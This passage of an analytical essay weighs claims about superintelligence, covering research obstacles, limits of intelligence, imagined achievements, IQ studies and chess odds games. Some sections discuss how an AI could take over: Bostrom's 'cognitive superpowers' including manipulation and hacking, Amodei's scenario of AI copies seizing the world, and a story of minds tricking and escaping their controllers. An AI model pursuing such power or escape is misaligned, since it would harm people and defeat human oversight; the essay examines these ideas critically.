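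For the last route, Genewein and colleagues distinguish three kinds of improvement, each with a parallel in human history. AI systems could rewrite their own designs, as evolution rewrites genes. They could accumulate useful knowledge, as culture does, or divide the work among specialists. In recent millennia, people have relied mainly on culture and specialisation because their genes change slowly, but machines could also change their designs quickly.

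Genewein and colleagues list seven things that could slow this down. Developers could run out of good training data, money or energy. Neural networks could be the wrong method, research could become too difficult, or governments and the public could choose to slow AI down. They think the difficulty of research may be a minor obstacle, at least for the thinking involved. Keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If the number of artificial researchers grew tenfold a year, AI developers could run 18 times as many after about 15 months, though experiments would still take time.

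The remaining two obstacles bear more directly on how far a machine could surpass people. One is an "abstraction barrier", which means that a system that learns from human writing may only be able to recombine human concepts. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a model given an equally vast amount of text, but with only the science known before Newton, could reason its way to general relativity. They are probably right, but no person of the time could have done it either. People needed more than two centuries of experiments and new mathematics, so the example doesn't show that machines are worse at forming concepts. The other obstacle is evaluation. Once no person can check a system's answers, its developers will find it hard to tell whether a change has made it more intelligent or just better at passing tests.

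Their report suggests possible answers to each obstacle and leaves open how serious each one will be.

### What would better thinking consist of?

Computing power matters only if a mind can use it to think better. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala looks at what human experts do differently from beginners and asks whether a machine could do more of it. Practice has taught experts which features of a situation matter, so they often see immediately what to do and rarely compare every option.

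Sotala gives the example of a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was too hot and strangely quiet. He felt something was wrong and ordered everyone out, just before the floor collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he didn't know existed. He attributed his decision to extrasensory perception until an interviewer helped him reconstruct his reasons.

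People develop this kind of judgement only where they get quick, clear feedback. Weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges tend to perform well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and parole officers, who get poorer feedback, tend to perform badly. A machine that learned from the same poor feedback might not do much better, however large it was. Where the feedback is good, it could learn from far more cases than anyone sees in a career and notice signs that people miss.

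In unfamiliar situations, experts have to imagine what might have happened and what could happen next. Sotala takes his evidence from a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues. Its best participants, called superforecasters, had no special expertise in most of the subjects. A perfect score was 0, and always answering 50 per cent would give 0.5. In the first year the superforecasters scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. By the end of the second year, when they were also working in teams, the superforecasters had reached 0.07. Their forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than other people's forecasts 100 days ahead.

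The superforecaster Bill Flack had to estimate whether investigators would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. He first checked whether polonium could still be detectable after several years. He then listed ways it could have got there, including poisoning by Israel, poisoning by a Palestinian rival and later contamination by someone who wanted to frame Israel, and looked into what each would require. This is slow work, and a person who follows one possibility too far can lose sight of the rest. Sotala suggests that a machine could investigate every possibility at the same time and combine the results. On his account, much better thinking could consist of familiar human methods applied to more cases and more possibilities at once.

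### Near the ceiling or near the floor?

Chollet doubts that there is much room for better thinking of this kind. In posts from March 2026, which Noahpinion quotes, he calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". The ratio is how much general understanding a mind gets from a given amount of experience. Like the efficiency of an engine, it has a maximum, and Chollet thinks clever people are already fairly close to it. Noah Smith had suggested something similar a year earlier. He observed that the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when he talks about maths, but would sound like any fairly smart person when recommending a film or a place for lunch. Perhaps nobody can be much better at everyday recommendations like these.

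The idea of a maximum has a mathematical basis. Genewein and colleagues explain that Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method, learns from data as efficiently as possible, on average over all computable environments. But no computer can carry it out exactly, and nobody has measured how close people come to it. People do learn from much less data than machines. A twenty-year-old has heard and read perhaps a few hundred million words, while OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion words and parts of words. People therefore learn far more efficiently than GPT-3, but the maximum could still be far above both.

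Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* cites further evidence for Chollet's view. People solve about 85 per cent of the puzzles in ARC, Chollet's test of learning from a few examples, while AI systems scored much lower. The gap has since closed on the original version of the test, where the ARC Prize Foundation reported a score of 97.5 per cent in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026). The new score doesn't refute Chollet, because the model had learned from far more text than any person could read.

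Towell, a blogger, mainly disagrees with Chollet's claim that external tools can give people most of a machine's other advantages. He replies that a notebook can store 500 facts, but its owner can think about only around seven of them together, and so would miss a pattern that involves all 500. His example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which depend on interactions among hundreds or thousands of parts. This is a good reply, although AlphaFold learned from a large collection of protein structures that people had worked out in laboratories.

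Towell also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best on every possible problem. That argument is weaker, because the theorem counts all conceivable problems equally, including those with no pattern to find, and it limits machines as much as people.

Even if Chollet is right about the ratio, what a mind achieves also depends on how much experience it processes. A mind as efficient as a human's, but ten thousand times faster and with far more experience, would understand much more than any person.

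Bostrom's suggestion that humans are the stupidest species capable of starting a technological civilisation, which organism.earth quotes, points the other way. Evolution raises intelligence slowly, whereas civilisation grows quickly once it begins, so the first species intelligent enough to start one should build it before evolution can make the species much smarter. Farming began only about 480 generations ago, but in Yudkowsky's example even a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage needed 875 generations to spread.

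The argument's weak point is the roughly 12,000 generations that passed before farming began. If the climate held people back, they may already have been clever enough to farm, and evolution had plenty of time to take them past the minimum intelligence needed. A civilisation also requires hands, language and life on land, and an animal could have had the intelligence long before it had the rest. The first species to build cities therefore need not be the least intelligent one capable of it.

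Bostrom and Chollet could both be right, because Bostrom compares humans with the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation, Chollet compares them with the best possible mind, and the minimum might be close to the maximum. Walsh sees no reason to think that human intelligence is near whatever limits exist, but equally little reason to think it is far below them. Differences among people show that there is some room above the average, since von Neumann's brain had the same physical limits as everyone else's.

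## What are such minds imagined to accomplish?

Minds could be far more capable than ours without anyone knowing what they would do. People who make the content claim, that we can name particular achievements of a superintelligence, usually offer a list that might include cures for most diseases, factories that build with single molecules, an economy that doubles every few years and the settlement of other galaxies. These achievements have very different kinds of support.

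| Kind of support | Example | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Nature already does it | A machine that builds copies of itself, as bacteria do | Whether anyone could design one, and how soon |
| Known physics permits it, but nobody has built it | A probe that reaches another galaxy | Whether the calculation has missed an obstacle |
| People are already making progress on it | Preventing most deaths from cancer | How much faster it would go |
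| Nobody has said how it would work | Persuading anyone of anything | Whether it is possible at all |

Confidence that each feat is possible should fall from the top of the table to the bottom. A bacterium can copy itself in 20 minutes, so self-copying machines are certainly possible. No object has ever travelled to another galaxy and settled there, so we have to rely on a calculation instead of an example. Falling death rates from cancer show that people are making progress, but not how much more thinking would help. For unlimited persuasion there is no method to check, so any probability would be little more than a guess.

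### Factories that build with molecules

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed molecular manufacturing in the 1980s, and Bostrom later listed it among the things a superintelligence could develop quickly. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described "assemblers", devices that would join reactive molecules by holding them in exactly the right position. He expected assemblers to build almost anything without pollution, and warned that self-copying ones could threaten life on Earth.

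Cells already do something similar. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, joins amino acids one at a time in the order the genes specify. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, treats this as proof that some kinds of atomically precise manufacturing are possible. That is right, but ribosomes work in water and make only proteins, while Drexler wanted to make materials such as diamond with machinery that works dry.

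His best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow carbon molecules. In 2001 Smalley argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction. Because the fingers would be made of atoms, he argued, they would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atoms they held would stick to them. The two men then debated by letter in *Nanotechnology* (2003), a feature in the magazine Chemical & Engineering News with an introduction by Rudy Baum.

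Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. His devices would position whole molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours during a reaction, and ribosomes also work without fingers. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a particular reaction, could do precise chemistry. But he said that enzymes work only in water, and that no living thing makes steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. He asked Drexler to describe any enzyme chemistry he had that worked without water.

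Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Tiny conveyors would bring molecules together, and computers would control the machinery. In a liquid, molecules collide at random and many react in unwanted ways, but a machine could keep them apart until the right moment. The factory would also be very productive, because a moving part a million times smaller can repeat its motion a million times as often. Smalley compared pushing two molecules together to pushing a boy and a girl together and expecting them to fall in love. He argued that the wrong reaction would usually occur, and suspected that the reactions that worked reliably would make "a very, very short list".

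Drexler was right about the fingers. Smalley was also too strict about water, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents with hardly any water. The length of Smalley's list was a better objection, and Drexler answered it with theoretical calculations because there were few experiments to cite. A 2004 article in The New Atlantis, an American journal, concluded that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's version. But nobody had shown that it worked either. In 2006 a review by the US National Research Council found that scientists could not yet reliably predict which reactions such a system could perform, how fast, or with how many errors.

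Experimenters have since achieved small parts of the idea. In 2013 chemists at the University of Manchester announced a molecular machine that moved along a track and joined amino acids in a set order. It took about 12 hours to add each one, while a ribosome adds some 20 a second. Biochemists can now design new proteins on a computer, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on this. A superintelligence could very probably make new molecular machines of the kind found in cells. But nobody has built Drexler's dry factory, which depends on chemistry that has not been demonstrated on a useful scale.

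### Settling other galaxies

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, calculated in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013) how a civilisation could send machines to every galaxy within reach. Their plan has three stages:

1. Robots take the planet Mercury apart and turn it into solar collectors around the Sun. Each batch of collectors powers the mining for the next, so the work speeds up and takes about 31 years.
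2. The collectors power launchers that fire at least one probe at each galaxy.
3. On arrival, each probe slows down with a rocket and builds copies of itself, which spread to the other stars in that galaxy.

The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away from us, so a faster probe can reach more of them. In "Eternity in Six Hours", Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes could reach about 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light and about 4 billion at 99 per cent of it. The title refers to roughly how long the Sun takes to produce the energy for the launches.

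Energy is not the main difficulty. Accelerating one tonne to half the speed of light takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ joules, and the Sun gives out 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules every second. With perfect equipment, about four seconds of the Sun's output would be enough to send a one-tonne probe to each of the 116 million galaxies. Real launchers would waste some of the energy, and faster or heavier probes would need much more, but they could draw on the Sun's output for far longer than four seconds.

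The probe itself is much less certain. In the most optimistic version, the part that has to start a new industry weighs 30 grams. An acorn weighs less than that and can grow into an oak that produces more acorns, but it needs soil, air and water. The probe would have to start with bare rock, after a journey of millions or billions of years in which a speck of dust could destroy it.

Armstrong and Sandberg wrote the paper to sharpen a puzzle about aliens. If settling the universe is this easy, it is strange that no aliens seem to have done it. Technological civilisations may be extremely rare, or may not want to spread. The plan might also contain an unnoticed mistake, which is always possible when the only evidence is a calculation.

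### A century of progress in a decade

Many forecasts describe the progress people are already making, but at a faster pace. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicts in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could bring the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He imagines a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. In Bostrom's terms, this is closer to speed and collective superintelligence than to quality superintelligence.

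Amodei argues that a few discoveries, about one a year, produce more than half of the progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as CRISPR, a technique for editing genes. He thinks abler researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, for three reasons. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill instead of luck. Many could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. And successful projects are often small and had little funding. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could work on many at once.

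His reasons are suggestive, though each has another possible explanation. Scientists who have made one discovery tend to get better laboratories and students, which help them make the next. CRISPR's importance is also much easier to see now that somebody has made it work. In the 1980s it was one of thousands of unexplained oddities in bacteria, and a cleverer biologist might still have needed to investigate many of the others.

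Amodei then lists what a century of biology might contain. He expects reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, cures for most genetic diseases and most mental illness, prevention of Alzheimer's disease, and a human lifespan of 150 years. Cancer deaths and new cases could both fall by 95 per cent or more. He says the list doesn't rest on any rigorous method and will almost certainly be wrong in its details.

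Two of these forecasts go further than the trends Amodei cites for them. Death rates from cancer have been falling by about 2 per cent a year, and at that pace a 95 per cent reduction would take about 148 years. He also calls a lifespan of 150 "on trend", because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 during the twentieth century. As he acknowledges, most of that gain came from preventing early deaths, many of them in childhood. An American aged 65 could expect to live about 12 more years in 1900 and about 18 in 2000, a much smaller gain. His better evidence is that some turtles live for 200 years and that certain drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent. This shows that animals can age more slowly, but not that people could within ten years.

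MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar forecast for technology as a whole. To show what a century of progress in a decade would be like, they imagine the events after 1925 happening ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb test would come in early 1927, and people would walk on the Moon in mid-1929.

MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would require research effort to grow at least 600-fold over that decade. The number is so large because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. Research effort currently grows by about 4 per cent a year, which would make it about 50 times larger after a century. Making the same progress ten times as fast would take ten times the effort at every stage, and so about 500 times today's effort by the end. Allowing for researchers who duplicate one another's work raises the figure further.

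They think AI could supply far more than this. Even on their conservative assumptions, AI research effort would grow ten-million-fold in the decade after it matched human effort. They raise the requirement from 600-fold to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, and still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

But their century of progress is an average over all fields. They point out that it could happen with no progress in medicine, if mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation advanced quickly enough. So someone could accept their forecast and still doubt Amodei's. A century of progress in mathematics would also change most people's lives much less than a century of progress in medicine.

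Forecasts of this kind usually allow more doubt about the date than about the direction. The philosopher Dan Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, argues in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that their best arguments show at most that enthusiasts are wrong about speed and scale. That seems right for cancer, which people would probably continue to reduce without any AI, but less obviously right for a lifespan of 150, where there is no comparable record of progress.

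### An economy that doubles every few years

The world economy has recently grown by about 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in 23 years. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson examined whether growth could exceed 30 per cent a year. At that rate, the economy would double in less than three years and be almost 14 times larger after a decade.

The idea depends on AI and robots being able to replace human workers. In a common economic model, capital such as machines and buildings earns a third of income, and doubling it while the number of workers stays the same raises output by only 26 per cent. Each further doubling costs more and adds the same percentage, so growth based only on building machines slows down. If factories could also make the workers, the economy could double both, which would double output, and then use the extra output to build more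 of each. If the new workers included researchers who improved the technology, each doubling could take less time than the one before.

MacAskill and Moorhouse call this an "industrial explosion". They estimate that output could eventually double every few years or even every few months, based on how quickly today's factories can produce goods worth as much as the factories themselves. They mention that living things can double in days or weeks, which suggests that even faster growth is physically possible. But organisms are an imperfect guide to economies. Algae need only sunlight, water and a few nutrients, while a chip factory depends on thousands of specialised suppliers that would all have to grow too.

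In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), the economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu considered nine objections to the forecast of explosive economic growth from AI, including regulation and shortages of other inputs. They found most of the objections unlikely to be decisive, and concluded that explosive growth was plausible but that nobody could yet be highly confident of it. The forecast has a clear mechanism and some historical precedent, since farming and industry both sped up economic growth. But it assumes machines that can do nearly every job, including physical ones.

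### Learning physics from a falling apple

Yudkowsky makes a more surprising claim, that a superintelligence could learn an enormous amount from very little evidence. He defends it in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. One night, stars begin to change at a rate of one per second, each becoming 256 times brighter or dimmer. The changes stop after almost seven weeks, having conveyed 4,194,304 bits.

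Physicists and codebreakers notice that the message nearly repeats itself at regular intervals, and work out that it is a grid. Ten years later a second grid arrives, slightly different from the first. The physicists conclude that the grids are successive frames of a film that shows objects moving in a world with five spatial dimensions. By the third frame they have a good theory of that world's physics. The film turns out to come from slow and rather stupid aliens who are running our universe as a simulation. Over what feels to the aliens like three days, and to humanity like half a billion years, the humans study the aliens, trick them and escape their control.

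Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny fraction of the information in what he saw. He claims that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He accepts that data limits what anyone can learn, since one bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. But this limit is very high, because 20 well-chosen bits are enough to pick out one possibility from a million, and a webcam frame contains millions of bits.

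The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, objects that most of those bits are about the wrong things. In Newton's theory, all masses attract one another, but two apples dropped side by side don't visibly approach each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton, which would move each of them about a millionth of a millimetre in ten seconds. A light breeze pushes billions of times harder. To explain the fall by Newton's law, the machine would have to suppose that something about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple was just out of view. It would be simpler to assume that things fall, or that the camera was in an accelerating spaceship.

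Titotal shows readers a picture of an apple and another of some grass, asks them to imagine deducing general relativity from these, and then reveals that both are computer graphics. The software that made them contained neither Newton's nor Einstein's theory of gravity. Physicists came to prefer Einstein's theory because of measurements that no film of an apple could provide, such as a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century.

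This is a convincing argument that the machine couldn't know general relativity was true. But Yudkowsky claimed only that it would consider the theory, which is less absurd than it sounds. Einstein started from the idea that gravity feels exactly like being in an accelerating spaceship, and a mind that could work through a vast number of possible laws might include his. Still, one hypothesis among millions is not much use until there is evidence for it. The story makes finding that evidence look easy, because the aliens send a clean recording and Yudkowsky, as the author, decides which of the physicists' guesses turn out to be right.

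### Strategy, persuasion and power

Bostrom's 2014 book lists six "cognitive superpowers", tasks that would matter greatly in a struggle for control and at which a superintelligence could excel:

- improving its own intelligence
- strategy
- social manipulation
- hacking
- technological research
- economic production

A machine that had only the first could use it to acquire the other five. Bostrom also warns against imagining a superintelligence as a clever but socially awkward person, since a machine could be as good at understanding people as at mathematics.

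The list describes results but gives little detail about how a machine would achieve them. Bostrom defines strategy, for example, as planning to reach distant goals and overcoming intelligent opposition. Saying that a superintelligence would be overwhelmingly good at this mostly restates the claim that it would be powerful. A detailed story about how it would win can make that claim seem more likely without adding any evidence.

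Some of the six still have much better support than others. Hacking exploits mistakes in software, and software has plenty of them. Williams reports that AI systems found thousands of previously unknown weaknesses in widely used programs in 2026 alone. Persuasion is harder to judge. Confidence tricksters and cult leaders have led people to do extraordinary things, so a machine could presumably do the same on a larger scale. But they fail with most people, and often choose their victims carefully. No one has ever been able to persuade whoever they liked of whatever they liked, and nobody has explained how greater intelligence would make that possible.

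In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei argues for taking the danger seriously without relying on any single superpower. He imagines a country of 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman, who act ten times as fast as everyone else. If they divided their work among fields such as cyber operations, technology and statecraft, he thinks they would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world". Their lack of bodies might not stop them, because they could control robots, and people already do a lot of work for others they have never met.

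Amodei's comparison is more persuasive than a list of abilities, since human countries have often dominated their neighbours with smaller advantages than such an AI would have. But the analogy is imperfect, because real countries start with land, factories and armies, while a country in a data centre would depend on other people for its electricity. Amodei also distrusts confident predictions that AI would try to seize power, and warns about "how easy it is for clean-sounding stories to end up being wrong". He is discussing what AI would want, but his warning applies equally well to stories about what it could achieve.

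### Would narrower machines be enough?

In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), John Sotos, a doctor and retired US Air Force colonel, argues that extreme intelligence matters much less than people think. He distinguishes a mind from the tools it controls. Stalin was not superintelligent, but he controlled the Soviet security services, and a million people died in two years. He could not have done that in Switzerland with the same brain. Snakes have tiny brains and kill about 100,000 people every year.

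Sotos uses the word "savant" for software that far exceeds people in only one or a few areas, such as a pocket calculator or a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A superintelligence has to excel at nearly everything, so savants that excel at one dangerous thing should arrive earlier, and people who want to do harm could use them.

He supports this with a calculation. Suppose 3,000 people could each end civilisation, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. Civilisation then has an even chance of lasting 231 years. Adding a superintelligence that poses the same risk as one of these people would shorten that period by only 28 days.

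The result depends heavily on treating the superintelligence as one more person. Sotos also considers a machine with a 5 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year, which he says is equivalent to adding about 50,000 dangerous people. In his example with 3,000 people, adding that machine would cut the 231 years to about 13. He argues that a world with 50,000 such people is nearer and more probable than a murderous machine. If so, people are the more urgent problem, but the machine would still matter.

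The objection is stronger for the achievements people hope for. AlphaFold only predicts the structures of molecules, yet MacAskill and Moorhouse note that it has predicted more than 200 million protein structures, which would in some ways have taken millions of researcher-years by experiment. Explosive growth needs very large numbers of machines that can do ordinary jobs. Armstrong and Sandberg assume better automation for their space probes, not minds that understand things people can't. Even Amodei's century of biology relies mostly on many fast copies of a very good scientist.

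Of the achievements described here, the falling-apple feat and the more extreme kinds of strategy and persuasion depend most clearly on quality superintelligence, meaning a mind that thinks better than any person. They also have the weakest support. A sceptic could therefore reject everything that depends on quality superintelligence and still expect most of the other achievements.

General ability could still bring such advances much sooner. Google DeepMind's researchers spent years building AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, even though they had decades of laboratory data to train it on. Someone also had to realise that a computer might solve this problem. A machine that was good at finding such problems and building a specialised program for each could produce similar programs for hundreds of fields, at least where the data already existed.

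## Do abler people and stronger players achieve proportionately more?

Nobody can test the power claim directly, because no superintelligence exists. But researchers can check whether abler people and stronger game players achieve proportionately more.

### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

In his November 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, François Chollet agreed that a person with an IQ of 130 usually does better in life than one with an IQ of 70, but he saw no evidence that an IQ of 170 brings any further advantage. The physicist Richard Feynman and James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, reportedly had IQs in the 120s, as do thousands of little-known scientists. Chollet argued that achievement depends heavily on circumstances, including the problems of the time and the tools and knowledge that civilisation provides. He concluded that exceptional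 intelligence alone does not give a person "proportionally exceptional power" over their circumstances.

Yudkowsky replied the following month. He joked that Chollet was himself a human surrounded by powerful artefacts that no less intelligent species could understand. His main point was that human brains all share nearly the same design, so the differences between people are too small to show what a much larger difference would do, just as comparing tall people with short ones would not show what an elephant can lift.

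This reply is reasonable, but if differences between people show so little, supporters of the power claim can't use von Neumann or Einstein as evidence either. Their remaining evidence is the comparison between species, which is a single case. The reply also assumes that the human range is narrow, yet chess programs took half a century to cross it.

Chollet's claim about high IQs is easier to check. Feynman's score is weak evidence. He was also among the top five in the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for American university students, so a school IQ test probably didn't measure most of what was unusual about him. To find out whether ability stops mattering at some level, researchers need to give a harder test to many people.

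### Mathematically precocious children

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth began in 1971 and has followed more than 5,000 people in five groups, according to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*. Researchers found most of them at about age 12 by giving them the SAT, an American university entrance test meant for people several years older. The SAT spread out their scores, whereas nearly all of these children would have scored close to full marks on a test for their own age.

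*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reports on more than 2,300 people in the top 1 per cent for ability, divided into four equal groups by their SAT scores at 13. More than 25 years later, people in the highest quarter were much more likely than those in the lowest to have a doctorate, a patent, a scientific or literary publication, or an income in the top 5 per cent. Even the lowest quarter did far better than the general population. Lubinski and Benbow conclude that there is no threshold beyond which more ability stops helping.

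High scorers might succeed because their scores got them into good universities, which select students with tests like the SAT. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008), in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, addressed part of this possibility by comparing 1,586 participants with others who had the same level of degree. Among people whose highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate, those with higher maths scores at 13 were still more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. Lubinski and Benbow report similar findings after allowing for the quality of the university.

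The study also followed 320 people whose maths or verbal scores put them in the top 1 in 10,000. Of these, 44 per cent earned a doctorate, compared with less than 2 per cent of the population, and 15 per cent had a patent, compared with 1 per cent. In a similar group of 259 at Duke University, the figures were 37 and 9 per cent.

These results are impressive but not proportionate to how rare the ability is. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* reports that 4.1 per cent of the study's first two groups, whose members were in the top 1 per cent, had tenure at a major research university about four decades later. Among the top 1 in 10,000, the figure was 7.5 per cent in the study's own group and 4.3 per cent in Duke's. So people a hundred times rarer were at most about twice as likely to get such a job. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because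 they had about ten fewer years to get tenure.

Counts like these also can't show how much a person achieved, since a minor improvement to a tin opener and the invention of the transistor would each count as a patent. If the ablest people make a few enormous contributions, a table of percentages will miss most of the difference. Medical Xpress (2007) quotes Benbow and Lubinski, the Vanderbilt psychologists who run the study, as writing that scientific expertise of this kind takes "much more than exceptional abilities", including opportunities and hard work. The people they identified in the 1970s are now in their sixties, and Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth's *Study Updates* (2026) announces another survey for January 2027.

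So Chollet was wrong that high ability stops making a difference, at least for scientific careers. He may still be right that ability makes only a modest difference compared with circumstances.

### Top earners in Sweden and Finland

A large Swedish study seems to support Chollet. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) compared the earnings of 59,000 men at around age 40 with their scores on a compulsory military test at 18 or 19. Better-paid men had higher scores on average, but only up to about €60,000 a year. Beyond that, the average score levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, a level roughly one man in six reaches. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them. Linköping University (2023) adds that doctors, lawyers, judges and members of parliament differ in prestige for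 reasons unrelated to their scores.

The three sociologists think luck and family background matter more at the top, though University of Amsterdam (2023) notes that they studied only cognitive skills, and only in Swedish men. The test was also too coarse to distinguish a fairly clever man from an exceptional one. It used a nine-point scale, and about 15 per cent of the men scored 8 or 9, according to Wash Park Prophet (2023), a blog that quotes the paper's methods.

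The economist Marko Terviö looked for the same levelling off in Finland, which has similar records, and didn't find it (*On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, preliminary draft, 2023). Finland and Sweden look remarkably alike except among the top tenth of earners, where the Finnish scores rise more steeply instead of levelling off. He got almost the same curve with a much finer measure of ability, so the nine-point scale probably doesn't explain the Swedish result. He considered differences in how the countries define earnings and in how seriously future high earners took the test, but couldn't explain why the results differed.

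Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö (2024), in *Steeper at the Top*, then examined over 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway and found the steep rise in both, so Sweden looks like the exception. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) quotes their finding that almost no top earners have the lowest scores, while some men with high scores earn very little.

The Swedish result would not rule out that extra ability helps. Keuschnigg and his colleagues measured how clever the highest earners are, not how much the cleverest men earn. Suppose ability decides who gets into the best-paid tenth of jobs, and luck decides which of the men in those jobs become rich. The richest men would then be no cleverer than the others in that tenth, but a cleverer man would still be more likely to get into it. When Terviö grouped the Finnish men by test score instead of by earnings, average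 earnings kept rising up to the highest scores.

But the average Finnish man in the top 1 per cent of earners outscored only about 80 per cent of other men on the test, and just 29 per cent of this group were in the highest of the nine bands. Invention depends more on ability. Terviö cites research in which about 7 per cent of Finnish men with the top score on one part of the test were inventors, compared with less than 1 per cent of those below the median. Salaries are also a poor measure of how much a person accomplishes, since a mathematician whose theorem changes an industry may earn less than the lawyer who handles the patents.

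### Chess with a missing piece

Games cover a much wider range of ability than studies of people do, since the best programs are far stronger than any human. But ordinary chess is weak evidence about power, because both players start with equal armies and the stronger one wins. A superintelligence would probably start with much less than humanity has.

Chess players have long made unequal games fair by giving odds, which means the stronger player starts with a piece missing. The handicap at which the two players score equally measures how much disadvantage the extra skill can overcome.

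The best evidence comes from special versions of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. Volunteers trained them for odds games, in which the program starts with fewer pieces than its opponent, and the grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs them on his home computers. A program that starts a rook down would lose to a perfect opponent whatever it played, so these versions choose moves that people tend to answer badly. They also avoid exchanging pieces and keep the position complicated.

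This approach works much better than playing strong chess in the ordinary way. Komodo Dragon was already far stronger than any person, but when it played grandmasters at knight odds, starting without one of its knights, it won only 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10. *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (Marcogio9, 2024) lists this as the best earlier result in official knight-odds matches against grandmasters. A year later, Leela was playing the world's best players without one of its rooks in blitz, where each side has a few minutes for the whole game. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports that it won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9 against identified grandmasters from the world's top 50.

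The Jerusalem event tested whether people would do better with more time. On 29 November 2025, members and guests of a chess club played 31 games against Leela, starting each game a rook ahead, with 90 minutes per side plus 30 seconds a move. Their average Elo rating was 2,166, the level of a strong club player. Leela used only as much time as it would in blitz, and played up to a dozen people at once. It won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Everyone who beat it had an accuracy of at least 97 per cent, measured by how closely their moves matched those of another program.

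In slower games, Leela with its handicap scored about as well as a player rated 2,321 would have done without one. In blitz it scored like a player rated 2,909, so the extra time was worth about 600 rating points to the humans. This matters for the power claim because people lose much less to a cleverer opponent when they can take their time, and a machine that thinks much faster than they do could force them to decide in a hurry.

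The table gives Kaufman's estimates of the rating a person needs to score half the points. The slow-game figures are official international ratings and the blitz figures are ratings from the website Lichess, which run higher, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Leela's handicap | Slow game | Blitz |
|---|---|---|
| A knight | About 2,600, a strong grandmaster | 3,200 |
| A rook | About 2,400, an international master | 3,050 |
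| Its queen for the opponent's knight | No estimate | 2,800 |
| Two knights | About 2,000 | No estimate |
| A queen | No estimate | 2,550 |

The knight, rook and queen estimates for blitz date from March 2025 and may be too low by now. A year later, Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games against the version of Leela that gives its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that humans took less than 14 per cent of the points in the first 300 games, so Kaufman allowed them an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed. Jeffery Xiong, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, lost overall on his first day but later won the prize by 20 points to 14.

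These results would have surprised most chess players a few years ago, so people can underestimate what skill is worth. But as the handicap grows, progressively weaker players can compete. At some point no amount of skill is enough to win, since a player with only a king can't checkmate anyone. Chess therefore supports a limited version of the power claim, in which greater ability can make up for a large shortage of resources but not every shortage.

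### Beating a superhuman Go program

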